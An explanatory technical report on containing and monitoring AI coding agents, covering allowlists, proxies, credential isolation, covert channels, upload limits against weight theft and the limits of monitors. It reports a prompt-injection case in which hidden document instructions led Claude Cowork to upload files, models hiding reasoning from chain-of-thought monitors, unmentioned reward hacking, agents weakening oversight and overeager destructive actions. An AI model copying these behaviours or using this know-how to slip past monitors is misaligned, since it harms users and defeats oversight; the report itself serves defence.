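The strictest rule is to allow no network access. A launcher can start the tests in a network namespace with no outside connection, and Docker has an option that does the same. The operator then has no traffic to inspect, but the agent can't install a missing package, look up documentation or deliver finished work to a remote repository. A harness inside the sandbox also can't reach its model.

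Anthropic's guide to secure deployment describes a container with no network interface, whose only opening leads to a proxy on the host. A proxy is a program that receives requests and forwards them to their destinations. Because all traffic has to pass through the proxy, the operator can enforce rules and log traffic there.

An **allowlist** restores some of the agent's usefulness by letting it connect to approved destinations. The simplest version is a firewall rule that permits certain network addresses. The firewall checks only the address and port of each connection, so it cannot distinguish between unrelated websites that share an address. Operators therefore usually list hostnames, such as `registry.npmjs.org`, and use a proxy to enforce the list.

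Claude Code's sandbox has a filtering proxy of this kind. Programs such as npm and curl use it automatically. According to Anthropic's documentation, most database drivers and the remote-login tool `ssh` don't, so they can't connect even to a permitted host. A developer who needs one of them has to run it outside the sandbox, where the file limits don't apply either.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a filtering proxy can't read which page a program requests, which account it uses or what data it sends. The proxy gets the hostname from the program itself, and Anthropic warns that hostile code could exploit this to reach hosts that aren't permitted. A permitted hostname can also point to an unexpected address. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has blocked hostnames that lead only to local addresses, such as the address of the internal service that gives a cloud machine information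 about itself.

How a sandbox handles hosts that aren't on its list of allowed hosts can matter more than the list itself. When a command needs a new host, Claude Code normally prompts the user for approval. In the mode that skips approval prompts, it permits unlisted hosts unless the operator has turned on a stricter setting. This probably explains how secrets left the sandbox in TNG Technology Consulting's test. In another mode, the model specifies the hosts each command needs, and a classifier reviews them along with the command. The permission ends when the command does, so the list doesn't grow over a long session, but the classifier can make mistakes.

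A **package mirror** is a server, controlled by the operator, that holds copies of packages. It removes one common reason for internet access, because the sandbox doesn't need to contact the public registry. The mirror can log every package an agent requests and block unapproved ones. The agent can't install packages the mirror lacks, and someone has to keep the copies up to date.

Many mirrors fetch missing packages from the public registry on demand. This is more convenient, but it sends the requested package names to that registry. The mirror also has network access that the sandbox lacks, so a flaw in the mirror can let an agent out of the sandbox. A package mirror was involved in an OpenAI incident in 2026.

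An **inspecting proxy** decrypts each request, applies its rules, then encrypts the request again and forwards it. The operator installs a certificate in the sandbox so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the real destination. The proxy can permit downloads but refuse uploads, or check which account a request uses. The open-source program mitmproxy can do this.

Inspecting decrypted traffic takes more work than filtering hostnames. Someone has to manage the certificates and write rules for each service, and some programs reject the substitute certificate. The proxy also handles passwords and private messages in readable form, which makes it a sensitive part of the trusted computing base. Hostile code can still encrypt or disguise a secret before sending it, so a rule that searches for the secret may miss it. A proxy can also decrypt traffic without checking its content. For example,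 Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic so the proxy can insert credentials, but the setting doesn't filter content.

### How files left Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork had both a virtual machine and a hostname allowlist when Anthropic released it as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how a user's documents could still leave through api.anthropic.com. The allowlist included this Anthropic service because Cowork can't work without it, but the service also stores files for Anthropic's customers.

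In the demonstration, hidden instructions in a document led Claude to upload a confidential file to another customer's account. Cowork didn't ask the user to approve anything. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the proxy let the upload through because the hostname was on its allowlist.

PromptArmor, a security company, says the researcher Johann Rehberger reported the weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic acknowledged the report but didn't fix the problem. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025, but names Claude Code as the affected product.

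PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model. In a separate test, the user uploaded a malicious guide for developers, and the attack succeeded against Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting prompt injection. PromptArmor doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the demonstrations show that the leak was possible but not how likely it was.

Anthropic described the case in May without naming PromptArmor, and Willison recognised it as the leak from January. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because permission to contact a service includes permission to use every function it offers.

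A developer may add github.com to an allowlist so that an agent can download code. That entry also lets the agent publish code, post comments or send data to a stranger's repository. Anthropic's documentation warns specifically about broad domains like this one. Before adding a host, an operator should find out who else could receive data through it. A server that only offers downloads is much safer to allow than a service where anyone can open an account.

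Anthropic fixed Cowork by putting a proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept and inspect requests to Anthropic's service. The proxy passes on only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, a temporary credential for that session. Claude can still send files to Anthropic, but it can't use another customer's key to send them to that customer's account. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

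Anthropic couldn't make this check on its servers, because a Cowork request looks the same there as a request from any other customer's program. The information that it came from Cowork is available only inside the virtual machine. But code that took over the virtual machine's kernel might be able to interfere with the proxy inside it, whereas it would have to escape the virtual machine to reach a proxy on the host.

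The fix also covers only Anthropic's service. If an administrator permits a file-sharing site, an agent could leak documents there in much the same way until someone writes a similar rule for that site's accounts.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Agents often need to log in to services, but they don't need to hold the passwords or keys. A proxy outside the sandbox can keep the credentials and attach them to requests.

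1. A program in the sandbox sends a request without a real credential.
2. The proxy checks whether the policy permits the destination.
3. The proxy adds the credential for that destination and forwards the request.
4. The service's response goes back to the program.

Puck, an open-source library, includes a small proxy that works this way. The proxy stores the credentials for each permitted host, and the firewall around the sandbox allows connections only to the proxy. Envoy, a widely used open-source proxy, can also add credentials to requests.

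Some programs won't run unless they find a credential in the expected place. Claude Code can give them a placeholder, which its proxy replaces with the real credential in requests to hosts that the user has chosen. The proxy must decrypt the traffic to do this. If the user hasn't turned on decryption, the service receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the real credential isn't exposed.

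Claude Code also has a less protective default. A user can hide only the secret part of a file by describing what that part looks like, but if the description matches nothing, the whole file stays readable.

If a proxy holds a key and never passes it into the sandbox, code in the sandbox can't steal it. A thief could use a stolen key from any computer until someone revoked it, but hostile code that has to go through the proxy can use the key only while the sandbox has access. The proxy can also log each use.

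The agent can still misuse the permission. If a GitHub credential allows its holder to delete a repository, the agent can request the deletion and the proxy will attach the credential as usual. Preventing this requires a credential with fewer rights or a proxy that checks the operation. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a check in the web version of Claude Code. The sandbox holds a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is sending code to the branch set for the session before it attaches the real GitHub credential. The agent could still send bad code to that branch.

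This separation fails if the sandbox contains another copy of the secret. Anthropic's deployment guide lists common places to check, including `.env` files in project folders and the `.npmrc` file, which may hold a registry password. A credential that can create new credentials is also a problem, because the agent could ask the service for a new key and receive it in the response.

### Lampson's confinement problem

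*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described the general problem half a century before AI agents existed. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Access rules can't keep the data away from the program, because the program needs the data to do its job.

Lampson divided the possible leaks into three kinds. They resemble the ways an accountant working in a client's office could pass the client's figures to a rival.

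- **Storage channels** are places where the program can write and an outsider can read. The accountant could leave a note in a filing cabinet that the rival also uses. One of Lampson's examples is a temporary file that the program's owner can open.
- **Legitimate channels** carry output that the program is supposed to produce. The accountant has to send an invoice, and the last digits of the amount could encode a figure. Lampson's example is the bill for running the program. Restricting the form of the bill can reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.
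- **Covert channels** are effects that nobody intended as communication. The accountant could switch a desk lamp on and off while the rival watches from the street. A program can similarly vary how hard it works the computer, while another program on the same machine measures the slowdown.

Lampson's division suits agents well, though later writers usually count storage channels as covert too. The Cowork leak used a legitimate channel, because the product had to send data to Anthropic. A package cache or memory file shared by several sessions is a storage channel. Lampson required a confined program to keep no information between uses, and giving an agent a fresh sandbox for each session has much the same effect.

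Covert channels are harder to remove because they don't depend on a bug. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that they are typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Two programs that share a processor can slow each other down even if the operating system has no flaws. To avoid this channel entirely, an operator would have to give each program its own hardware, which is expensive.

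Lampson considered total isolation, in which the confined program makes no calls to any other program, but rejected it as impractical. Even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak information. Instead, the customer could decide what goes into each channel. For instance, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, so the program could not affect the amount. For covert channels, the operating system could slow the program down or add meaningless disk activity to hide its pattern of work.

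Anthropic's fix for Cowork applies part of this idea. The proxy determines which session's token a request must carry, but the agent still chooses the rest of the request.

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. An operator who has blocked every known channel therefore can't be sure that none remain. For customers willing to accept some leakage, Lampson suggested the easier measure of limiting how much information a channel can carry.

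### What one bit per second can carry

If a program could send 1 bit per second by varying its load on the computer, it could send 86,400 bits, or 10.8 kilobytes, a day.

A 16-character password usually takes up 128 bits, so it would take about two minutes to leak through this channel. The weights of a large model take up roughly a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and would take about 250,000 years. The table compares this channel with a connection that allows a gigabyte a day at a steady rate.

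| Item | Approximate size | At 1 bit per second | At 1 gigabyte per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | 16 bytes | 2 minutes | Almost instantly |
| Source code file | 10 kilobytes | 22 hours | 1 second |
| Small add-on that adapts a model to a task | 100 megabytes | 25 years | 2.4 hours |
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 250,000 years | 2.7 years |

Interference from other programs would slow the first channel, but Lampson points out that a program can still get its message through by adding redundancy, as long as it has some effect on the system. Some older standards for secure computers accepted channels below 1 bit per second in most settings because removing them cost too much. That may be reasonable for protecting large archives, but a password is short enough to leak through such a slow channel.

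### Limits on outgoing volume

Ryan Greenblatt proposed using the size of model weights as a defence in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). If the machines that run a model can send out only a certain amount of data each day, even an attacker who fully controls them can't remove the weights faster than that limit allows. Unlike a filter that searches for suspicious content, the limit doesn't depend on recognising what the attacker sends.

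The operator can't set the limit below the volume of replies that customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model also takes up about a terabyte. A limit equal to normal traffic would then protect the weights for only one day. The estimate is rough, but the calculation is simple:

days needed = size of the weights ÷ (daily text × compression ratio)

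Compressing replies before they leave lets the operator set a lower limit on outgoing data without cutting off customers. Weights don't compress nearly as well, so an attacker gains much less from the same technique. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compress text that other models had written, and halved the compressed size by adapting the compressing model to different subjects. The companion post reports a resulting compression ratio (compressed size divided by original size) of 0.09 on real conversations with chatbots. If the operator lowered the limit by that ratio, a theft of the weights that would have taken one day would take about 11 days (1 ÷ 0.09).

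Rinberg and colleagues also tried a far more extreme method. A small model outside the restricted area drafts an answer, then improves it by asking ten yes-or-no questions of a large model inside. Only the large model's answers, 10 bits in total, have to leave the area. On harder tests, this corrected 7–38% of the problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve. The method isn't reliable enough to replace ordinary replies.

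A limit on outgoing data gives defenders time to notice someone stealing a model's weights, but a patient thief who goes undetected can still take them all. An attacker who uses the entire allowance should be easy to notice, because replies to customers can't get through. Using only a small share is harder to spot but takes much longer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth, combined with systems that can block unusual traffic. It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights without detection became very difficult.

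The same approach does little to protect small secrets. For the theft of a 16-character password to take a year, an operator would have to limit all outgoing traffic to about one bit every three days, and no agent could do useful work under that limit. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) likewise concludes that very low rate limits can slow bulk theft of weights but don't protect small secrets.

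*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, warns that the methods behind advances in AI can also be small enough to leak through a conversation or a visible screen. It recommends dividing this knowledge into compartments so that few people and systems have all of it.

A coding agent's sandbox usually holds no model weights, but a limit on outbound data volume could still slow the theft of a large customer database. It wouldn't protect a cloud key, which the operator should keep out of the sandbox.

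## Monitoring software: what it records and what it can judge

An allowlist can't show why an agent used a permitted host. Suppose the agent repairing auth.ts uploads that file to a file-sharing site, which the developer has allowed because the team keeps test data there. The user may have asked the agent to share the file with a colleague, or hidden instructions in a web page may have caused the upload. The proxy allows the upload in either case, so the developer needs monitoring to tell the two apart.

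Open-source monitoring tools record such an event at four levels. The table gives an invented but typical entry for each level, assuming a web page caused the upload.

| What the tool observes | Entry for the upload | What the entry lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Events on the host | `curl`, started from the harness's shell, opened `/project/auth.ts` and connected to an outside address | The user's request and the content of encrypted traffic |
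| Tool calls | The shell tool ran an upload command, which succeeded after 1.4 seconds | Anything the command's programs did without printing it |
| Single inputs and outputs | The command breaks no rule in the policy | The events before and after that piece of text |
| The whole transcript | The user asked for repaired tests, and the agent uploaded a file after reading a page that told it to | Reasoning that the model didn't write down |

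### Events on the host

Tools at the lowest level usually rely on **eBPF**, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and can't corrupt memory, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process calling `openat`. The program copies the event's details into a log.

Falco, a widely used tool, compares these events with a list of rules and raises an alert when one matches. An operator might write a rule to flag any process that reads a file of cloud keys. Tetragon, which grew out of the networking project Cilium, records similar events and can also kill the process or make the system call fail.

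A host record is good evidence of what happened, because the kernel performed the operations that the record lists. It also covers programs that print nothing, such as a malicious package that `npm test` loads. But it doesn't include the user's request. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, point out that an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same at the system level as a hijacked agent writing malicious code. Similarly, a rule against uploads would also flag an upload that the user wanted.

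Rules that flag unusual programs work fairly well on a web server, which runs the same few programs all year, but a coding agent starts shells, compilers and download tools that nobody listed in advance. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a filter that watches only `git` commands and so misses an agent doing the same job with other tools.

### Records of tool calls

A harness can record every tool call because it carries out the calls. AISI's testing framework, *Inspect*, logs each evaluation by default and includes a log viewer. Other harnesses use their own log formats, so a company with several kinds of agent may need a separate viewer for each.

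OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises such records, is trying to fix this. Its basic unit, the span, records an operation's name, start and end times, and other details. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common names for agents' operations, so that one program can display records from many harnesses. The arguments and results of a tool call are optional fields because they can contain private data. If the operator leaves them out, the record might show that the shell tool ran for 1.4 seconds but not what command it ran or what the command returned, so it would be of little use in investigating a leak.

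The names also keep changing. The conventions had the status "Development" in May 2026, and Greptime (2026), a database company, found no public timeline for a stable version. By August they had their own repository but the same status, according to the software company TrueFoundry. One release replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and later ones added details of tool calls and names for MCP traffic. An alert that searches for the old field will miss records that use the new one, without an error message. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing tools to keep their old names by default and let users opt in to the new ones. This keeps old alerts working, but two agents in one company may then label the same action differently.

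Even a complete record of tool calls doesn't show what a command does when it runs. If the model runs `npm run share` and the upload happens inside that script, the operator needs the host record to find it.

### Classifiers of single inputs and outputs

A classifier judges a piece of text, such as a web page, a command or a reply. Meta's LlamaFirewall includes a small model for detecting prompt injection and a scanner for insecure code. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets developers place checks at set points in an application, including user input, retrieved documents, tool calls and the final answer. The checks can be ordinary code or models.

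gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI that take a written policy along with the text to judge. The model returns a verdict and the reasoning behind it. An operator can therefore change the policy by editing a document, without training a new classifier.

A classifier can try to catch the upload by inspecting the web page before the agent's model reads it, the command before the harness runs it, and the file before it leaves. The page is the most promising place to look, because it contains the hidden instructions. The command is an ordinary upload to a permitted site. The file contains login code but no password, so a policy against sending credentials doesn't cover it.

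Anthropic inspects tool results in this way in Claude Code and Claude Cowork. It recommends checking the output of trusted tools as strictly as web pages, because a reputable connector can still deliver a document a stranger wrote. A small, fast model can check the results with little delay.

A developer can also give the classifier the user's request and more of the conversation, which helps it judge purpose but makes each check take longer.

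### Readers of transcripts and reasoning

Inspect Scout applies a set of questions or search patterns to stored transcripts, including Inspect's logs. Docent, from the research nonprofit Transluce, summarises and searches large collections of transcripts, so a tester can look for cheating in thousands of runs. Both use language models to read more material than a human team could. They are mainly research tools for reviewing finished runs.

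A **chain-of-thought monitor** reads what a model writes while working out its next step. For the upload, this text might include "The issue page asks for the source file, so I'll attach it". A monitor could then connect the upload to the page, whereas the command alone doesn't show why the model uploaded the file. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of monitoring as a unique opportunity for safety but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

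Monitors that read a model's reasoning are now common in the industry. AISI's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes language models that review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, alongside traditional security software. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

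Even a sincerely stated purpose can mislead the monitor. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, for example, a transcript would have shown an agent openly doing what its user asked.

### Linking requests to their effects

AgentSight, the open-source tool by Zheng and colleagues, combines the top and bottom levels. It works without changes to the agent's code.

1. An eBPF program copies the agent's messages to and from the model's server at the point where they aren't encrypted.
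2. Another eBPF program records process starts, file access and network connections, but only for the agent and the programs it started.
3. AgentSight links the two streams. It checks which process started which, whether an action came within about half a second of a model's reply, and whether a filename or address appears in both.
4. A second language model reads the linked record, with instructions to act as a security analyst, and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

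Zheng and colleagues staged an attack much like the upload. They told an agent to download and build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model gave the record a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the task.

AgentSight slowed Claude Code by a modest 2.9% on average (0.4% to 4.9% across three kinds of task), though the researchers ran each task only three times. They describe one successful detection but report no test of how often the second model raises false alarms during ordinary work. That rate would determine whether people keep the tool on.

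The design also has two weak points. The message probe depends on which encryption library the agent uses, so if the library is unfamiliar, the monitor records only host events. The second model reads text that an attacker may have written, and that text could contain instructions meant for the model. After a phishing prompt ended up on its own Slack, Anthropic concluded that the tools used to investigate an attack could also be targets.

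### When the written reasoning is incomplete

A chain-of-thought monitor is useful only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters, and models can increasingly reason without writing it down. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports AISI's measurements on mathematics problems that models had to solve with no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only 6-minute problems. Deciding to follow an instruction on a web page takes much less thought than these problems, so a model could do it without writing down any reasoning for the monitor to check.

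AISI found that models are also getting better at leaving things out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The result doesn't show how often models do this in normal use.

OpenAI's view of the problem changed during 2026. In March, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Its researchers found that models that predict text better also solve more problems without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can increase models' control over what they write. They call both measures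 imperfect stand-ins for what a monitor would miss.

Training can also make a model stop mentioning its misbehaviour without stopping the misbehaviour. In October 2026, Google reported an accidental case. According to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a penalty for taking shortcuts had by mistake also applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task, for example by changing a test so that it passes. (Researchers call this reward hacking.)

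According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the same period.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). This was a small training run that contributed to no released model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger runs. But when Google hid the reasoning from the scoring in a comparable run, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change.

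Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Customers can't check whether a developer has followed such a policy, and a developer can break it by accident, as the Google case shows. An operator's best remedy is to compare the reasoning with the actions, as Google's researchers did when they looked for shortcuts in the finished solutions.

Problems of this kind can also go unmeasured for a while. Cheng, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, notes that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring such control didn't exist yet.

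### Before the action or afterwards

A check must run before the upload to prevent it, since a review an hour later can only report it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes stopping an agent before it causes harm as a core approach. Inspect supports this with approval policies, which determine whether a model's tool call may go ahead.

A live check delays each command and has to judge it within seconds, based only on what has happened so far. A later reviewer can see the whole run and notice that several harmless-looking steps together copied a file out of the project. They can also compare runs from different days.

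Operators can reserve slow live checks for actions that may be impossible to undo, such as uploads, payments, messages and deletions, and leave ordinary edits to later review. A bad edit to auth.ts can wait for a reviewer as long as nobody uses the code before then, but an uploaded file can't be recalled once a stranger has downloaded it.

Some monitoring tools can report an action too late to stop it. Falco sends its alert after the system call, and the alert triggers a response only if the operator has connected Falco to a tool that reacts. AgentSight's second model runs in the background to avoid delaying the agent, so an upload may finish before the analysis arrives.

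Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results live, partly because, it argues, once a poisoned result has led the agent to send out data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, leaving nothing to detect later. That is true of a log that lists only actions, but a full transcript would also contain the poisoned text. An operator who stores tool results along with the calls can search them afterwards for instructions that the live classifier missed. The data will already have been sent, but the operator can find out how, and which other sessions read the same text.

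How often monitors miss attacks or raise false alarms, and how well people handle approval requests, are questions for the next section.

### Inside or outside the sandbox

A recorder inside the sandbox captures the most detail because it runs next to the programs it observes, but hostile code in the same sandbox may be able to stop it or change its files. A recorder outside the sandbox is much harder for that code to reach, though it may capture only limited detail about what happens inside.

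A strong boundary can hide a lot from monitoring software. Claude Cowork's virtual machine shut out companies' own endpoint detection and response software, which watches processes and files for signs of an attack. The software could detect the program that runs the virtual machine but nothing inside it, so an upload would have appeared as network traffic from that one process, with no command or filename attached. Corporate security teams asked why their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, which some of them must do to meet compliance requirements.

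Anthropic's answer so far is to export event logs after the fact, in OpenTelemetry's format. It advises other developers to expect the same conversation with customers early on. A customer who relies on the export has to trust Anthropic, because the log comes from the product being monitored, whereas the customer's own security software reports independently of Anthropic.

gVisor has a milder form of this problem. Its Sentry answers most system calls, so a tool on the host records the Sentry's few calls instead of the agent's many. gVisor can send its own stream of events to Falco, which restores most of the detail, but an attacker who takes over the Sentry could presumably falsify that stream.

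AgentSight runs outside the agent but on the same kernel. The agent can't open a file without going through the kernel, but code that takes over the kernel, or gets administrator rights on that machine, could switch off the recording. Zheng and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the places where AgentSight records "tamper-proof". If the agent runs in a microVM, AgentSight would have to run inside it too to record individual file accesses.

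A sensible compromise is to record inside and send every entry out at once to storage that the sandbox can add to but not change. Code that later takes over the sandbox can then suppress or fake new entries but can't rewrite the old ones, which should include the start of the attack. A sudden silence is a warning too. The operator can compare these entries with what a proxy outside recorded, and an upload that appears only in the proxy's log is a strong sign of trouble. (Altered records played a part in an OpenAI incident in 2026, which a later section describes.)

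The stored records also need protection. They can contain source code, customer data and any password that a command printed, so a poorly secured log archive may be a better target for attackers than the project itself.

### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any monitor of this kind, however much it records. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes mechanisms that watch the steps of one run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. They have no other information, such as the program's source code or what it would have done with different data. Firewalls, kernels and most other operating-system protections work this way, as does a harness that checks each tool call.

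Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only **safety properties**, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". A run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite step, and nothing later can undo the violation.

Schneider's main example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file.

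- Before any read, the monitor allows every step. When the program reads a file, the monitor notes the fact.
- After a read, the monitor allows everything except sending. If the program tries to send, the monitor stops it.

A run that sends, reads, calculates and sends again would end just before the second send. Strands Box has a rule of this form, which blocks web requests once an agent has read a customer file.

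Even a simple rule like this is hard to apply. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some of them buried deep in the system, and the rule's author has to find them all. The monitor must also receive every relevant step and be out of the program's reach, which is the formal version of the argument for putting recorders outside the sandbox. An agent's harness also sends each file the model reads to the model's server, so a literal ban on sending after reading would stop the repair of auth.ts on its second turn. The operator has to make an exception for that server, and then has to worry about what else the server can do with the data.

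Monitors can't enforce rules that something must eventually happen. Schneider's example is a shop that has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the shop from doing anything else before it delivers the goods, but can't make the shop deliver them. Nor can a monitor enforce "the agent will eventually tell the user about every error", because at each moment the report might still come. The rule would become enforceable if the agent had to report each error within ten further steps, but not if it had to report within ten seconds, because time keeps passing even if the monitor stops the agent.

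*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. AI agents perform both kinds. A harness can refuse to run a shell command, but if a web search runs on the model company's servers, the customer's program is usually notified only when the results arrive. The customer can turn off the search tool beforehand or review the searches later, but can't block an individual search.

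People usually want private data to follow the rule "no secret influences the output". This isn't a safety property, because it can't be judged from one run. Suppose two programs each read a customer's file and then print one word.

| | Customer has no debts | Customer has debts |
|---|---|---|
| Program A prints | Done | Done |
| Program B prints | Done | Finished |

Suppose program A reads a customer's file and always prints "Done", while program B reads the file and prints "Done" if the customer has no debts and "Finished" if the customer is in debt. Program B reveals whether the customer is in debt, and program A reveals nothing about the customer. When the customer has no debts, a monitor records the same steps for both programs, so it has to allow both or stop both. The programs differ only in what they would have printed for a customer in debt, which isn't part of the recorded run.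 Stopping every run that is about to print "Finished" wouldn't help, because the missing word would reveal the debt.

A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that prevents the influence, such as the ban on sending after reading, but this also stops program A, which did no harm. Most information-flow rules in real systems block harmless behavior in the same way, so an agent that has read the customer database can't then do even innocent work online.

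The theorem still applies to a language model that reads the transcript and can stop the run, however good its judgment, because it watches only one run. The model may guess, often correctly, that a summary reflects something in a confidential file, but it can't establish this from the summary alone. A tester could rerun the agent with a different secret and compare the outputs, a test that falls outside Schneider's class because it uses more than one run. Models vary their wording from run to run anyway, so the tester would need many repetitions to tell the secret's influence from chance. This is feasible in a laboratory but not for each upload in daily work.

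## Error rates, human approval and stopping a run

A monitor that can't identify harmful actions with certainty will miss some of them and flag some harmless ones. Its **detection rate** is the share of harmful actions it flags, and its **false-alarm rate** is the share of harmless actions it flags. The share of flagged actions that are harmful depends on both rates and on how common harmful actions are.

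### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and a monitor checks each one.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 1,000,000 | Assumed |
| Harmful actions among them | 100 | Assumed |
| Detection rate | 83% | Anthropic's figure for overeager actions caught by Claude Code's auto mode |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | Assumed |
| Harmful actions caught | 83 | 100 × 0.83 |
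| Harmful actions missed | 17 | 100 − 83 |
| False alarms | About 5,000 | 999,900 × 0.005 |
| Share of alerts that are real | About 1.6% | 83 ÷ (83 + 5,000) |

A reviewer would go through about 60 false alarms for each real one. At five minutes per alert, the company would need about 53 reviewers working eight-hour days.

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on the assumption of 100 harmful actions. With 1,000 harmful actions, 14% of the same monitor's alerts would be real, and with 10, less than 0.2% would be. Real rates of harmful actions are hard to estimate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions from a public dataset, but in 0.0% of sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. These are rates per session,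 and a session can contain hundreds of actions.

When incidents are very rare, a search flags far more transcripts for each one it finds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million transcripts flagged.

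Anthropic already knew of all four. An earlier, smaller search had found only three, because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap while assembling transcripts to share with METR. A monitor's detection rate covers only the material the monitor receives, so it doesn't count omissions like this.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally prompted the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

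The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again and writes out its reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This makes it harder for the agent, or a hostile web page, to manipulate the classifier into approving an action.

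| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 invented data thefts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In the worked example, the first stage alone would catch about 10 more harmful actions a day but raise about 80,000 more false alarms. Anthropic accepted the extra misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

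In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised, such as deleting a project's shared branches when asked to "clean up old branches". In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

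The miss rate can also be much higher on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used 128 tasks whose instructions left the scope or risk unclear. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. The classifier misjudged 64 of the 115. The other 51 never reached it, which fits the paper's finding that unchecked file edits were a major gap. A better classifier would not have blocked those 51. Because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, 81% isn't a typical miss rate.

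### What a second monitor adds

Suppose the company adds a second monitor that also misses 17% of harmful actions. If the two monitors' errors are independent, 2.9% of harmful actions get past both (0.17 × 0.17). If they miss exactly the same actions, 17% still get past both.

The company also has to decide whether one flag is enough to raise an alert. The table assumes that the monitors' errors are independent and that each monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

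| Rule | Caught, of 100 | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
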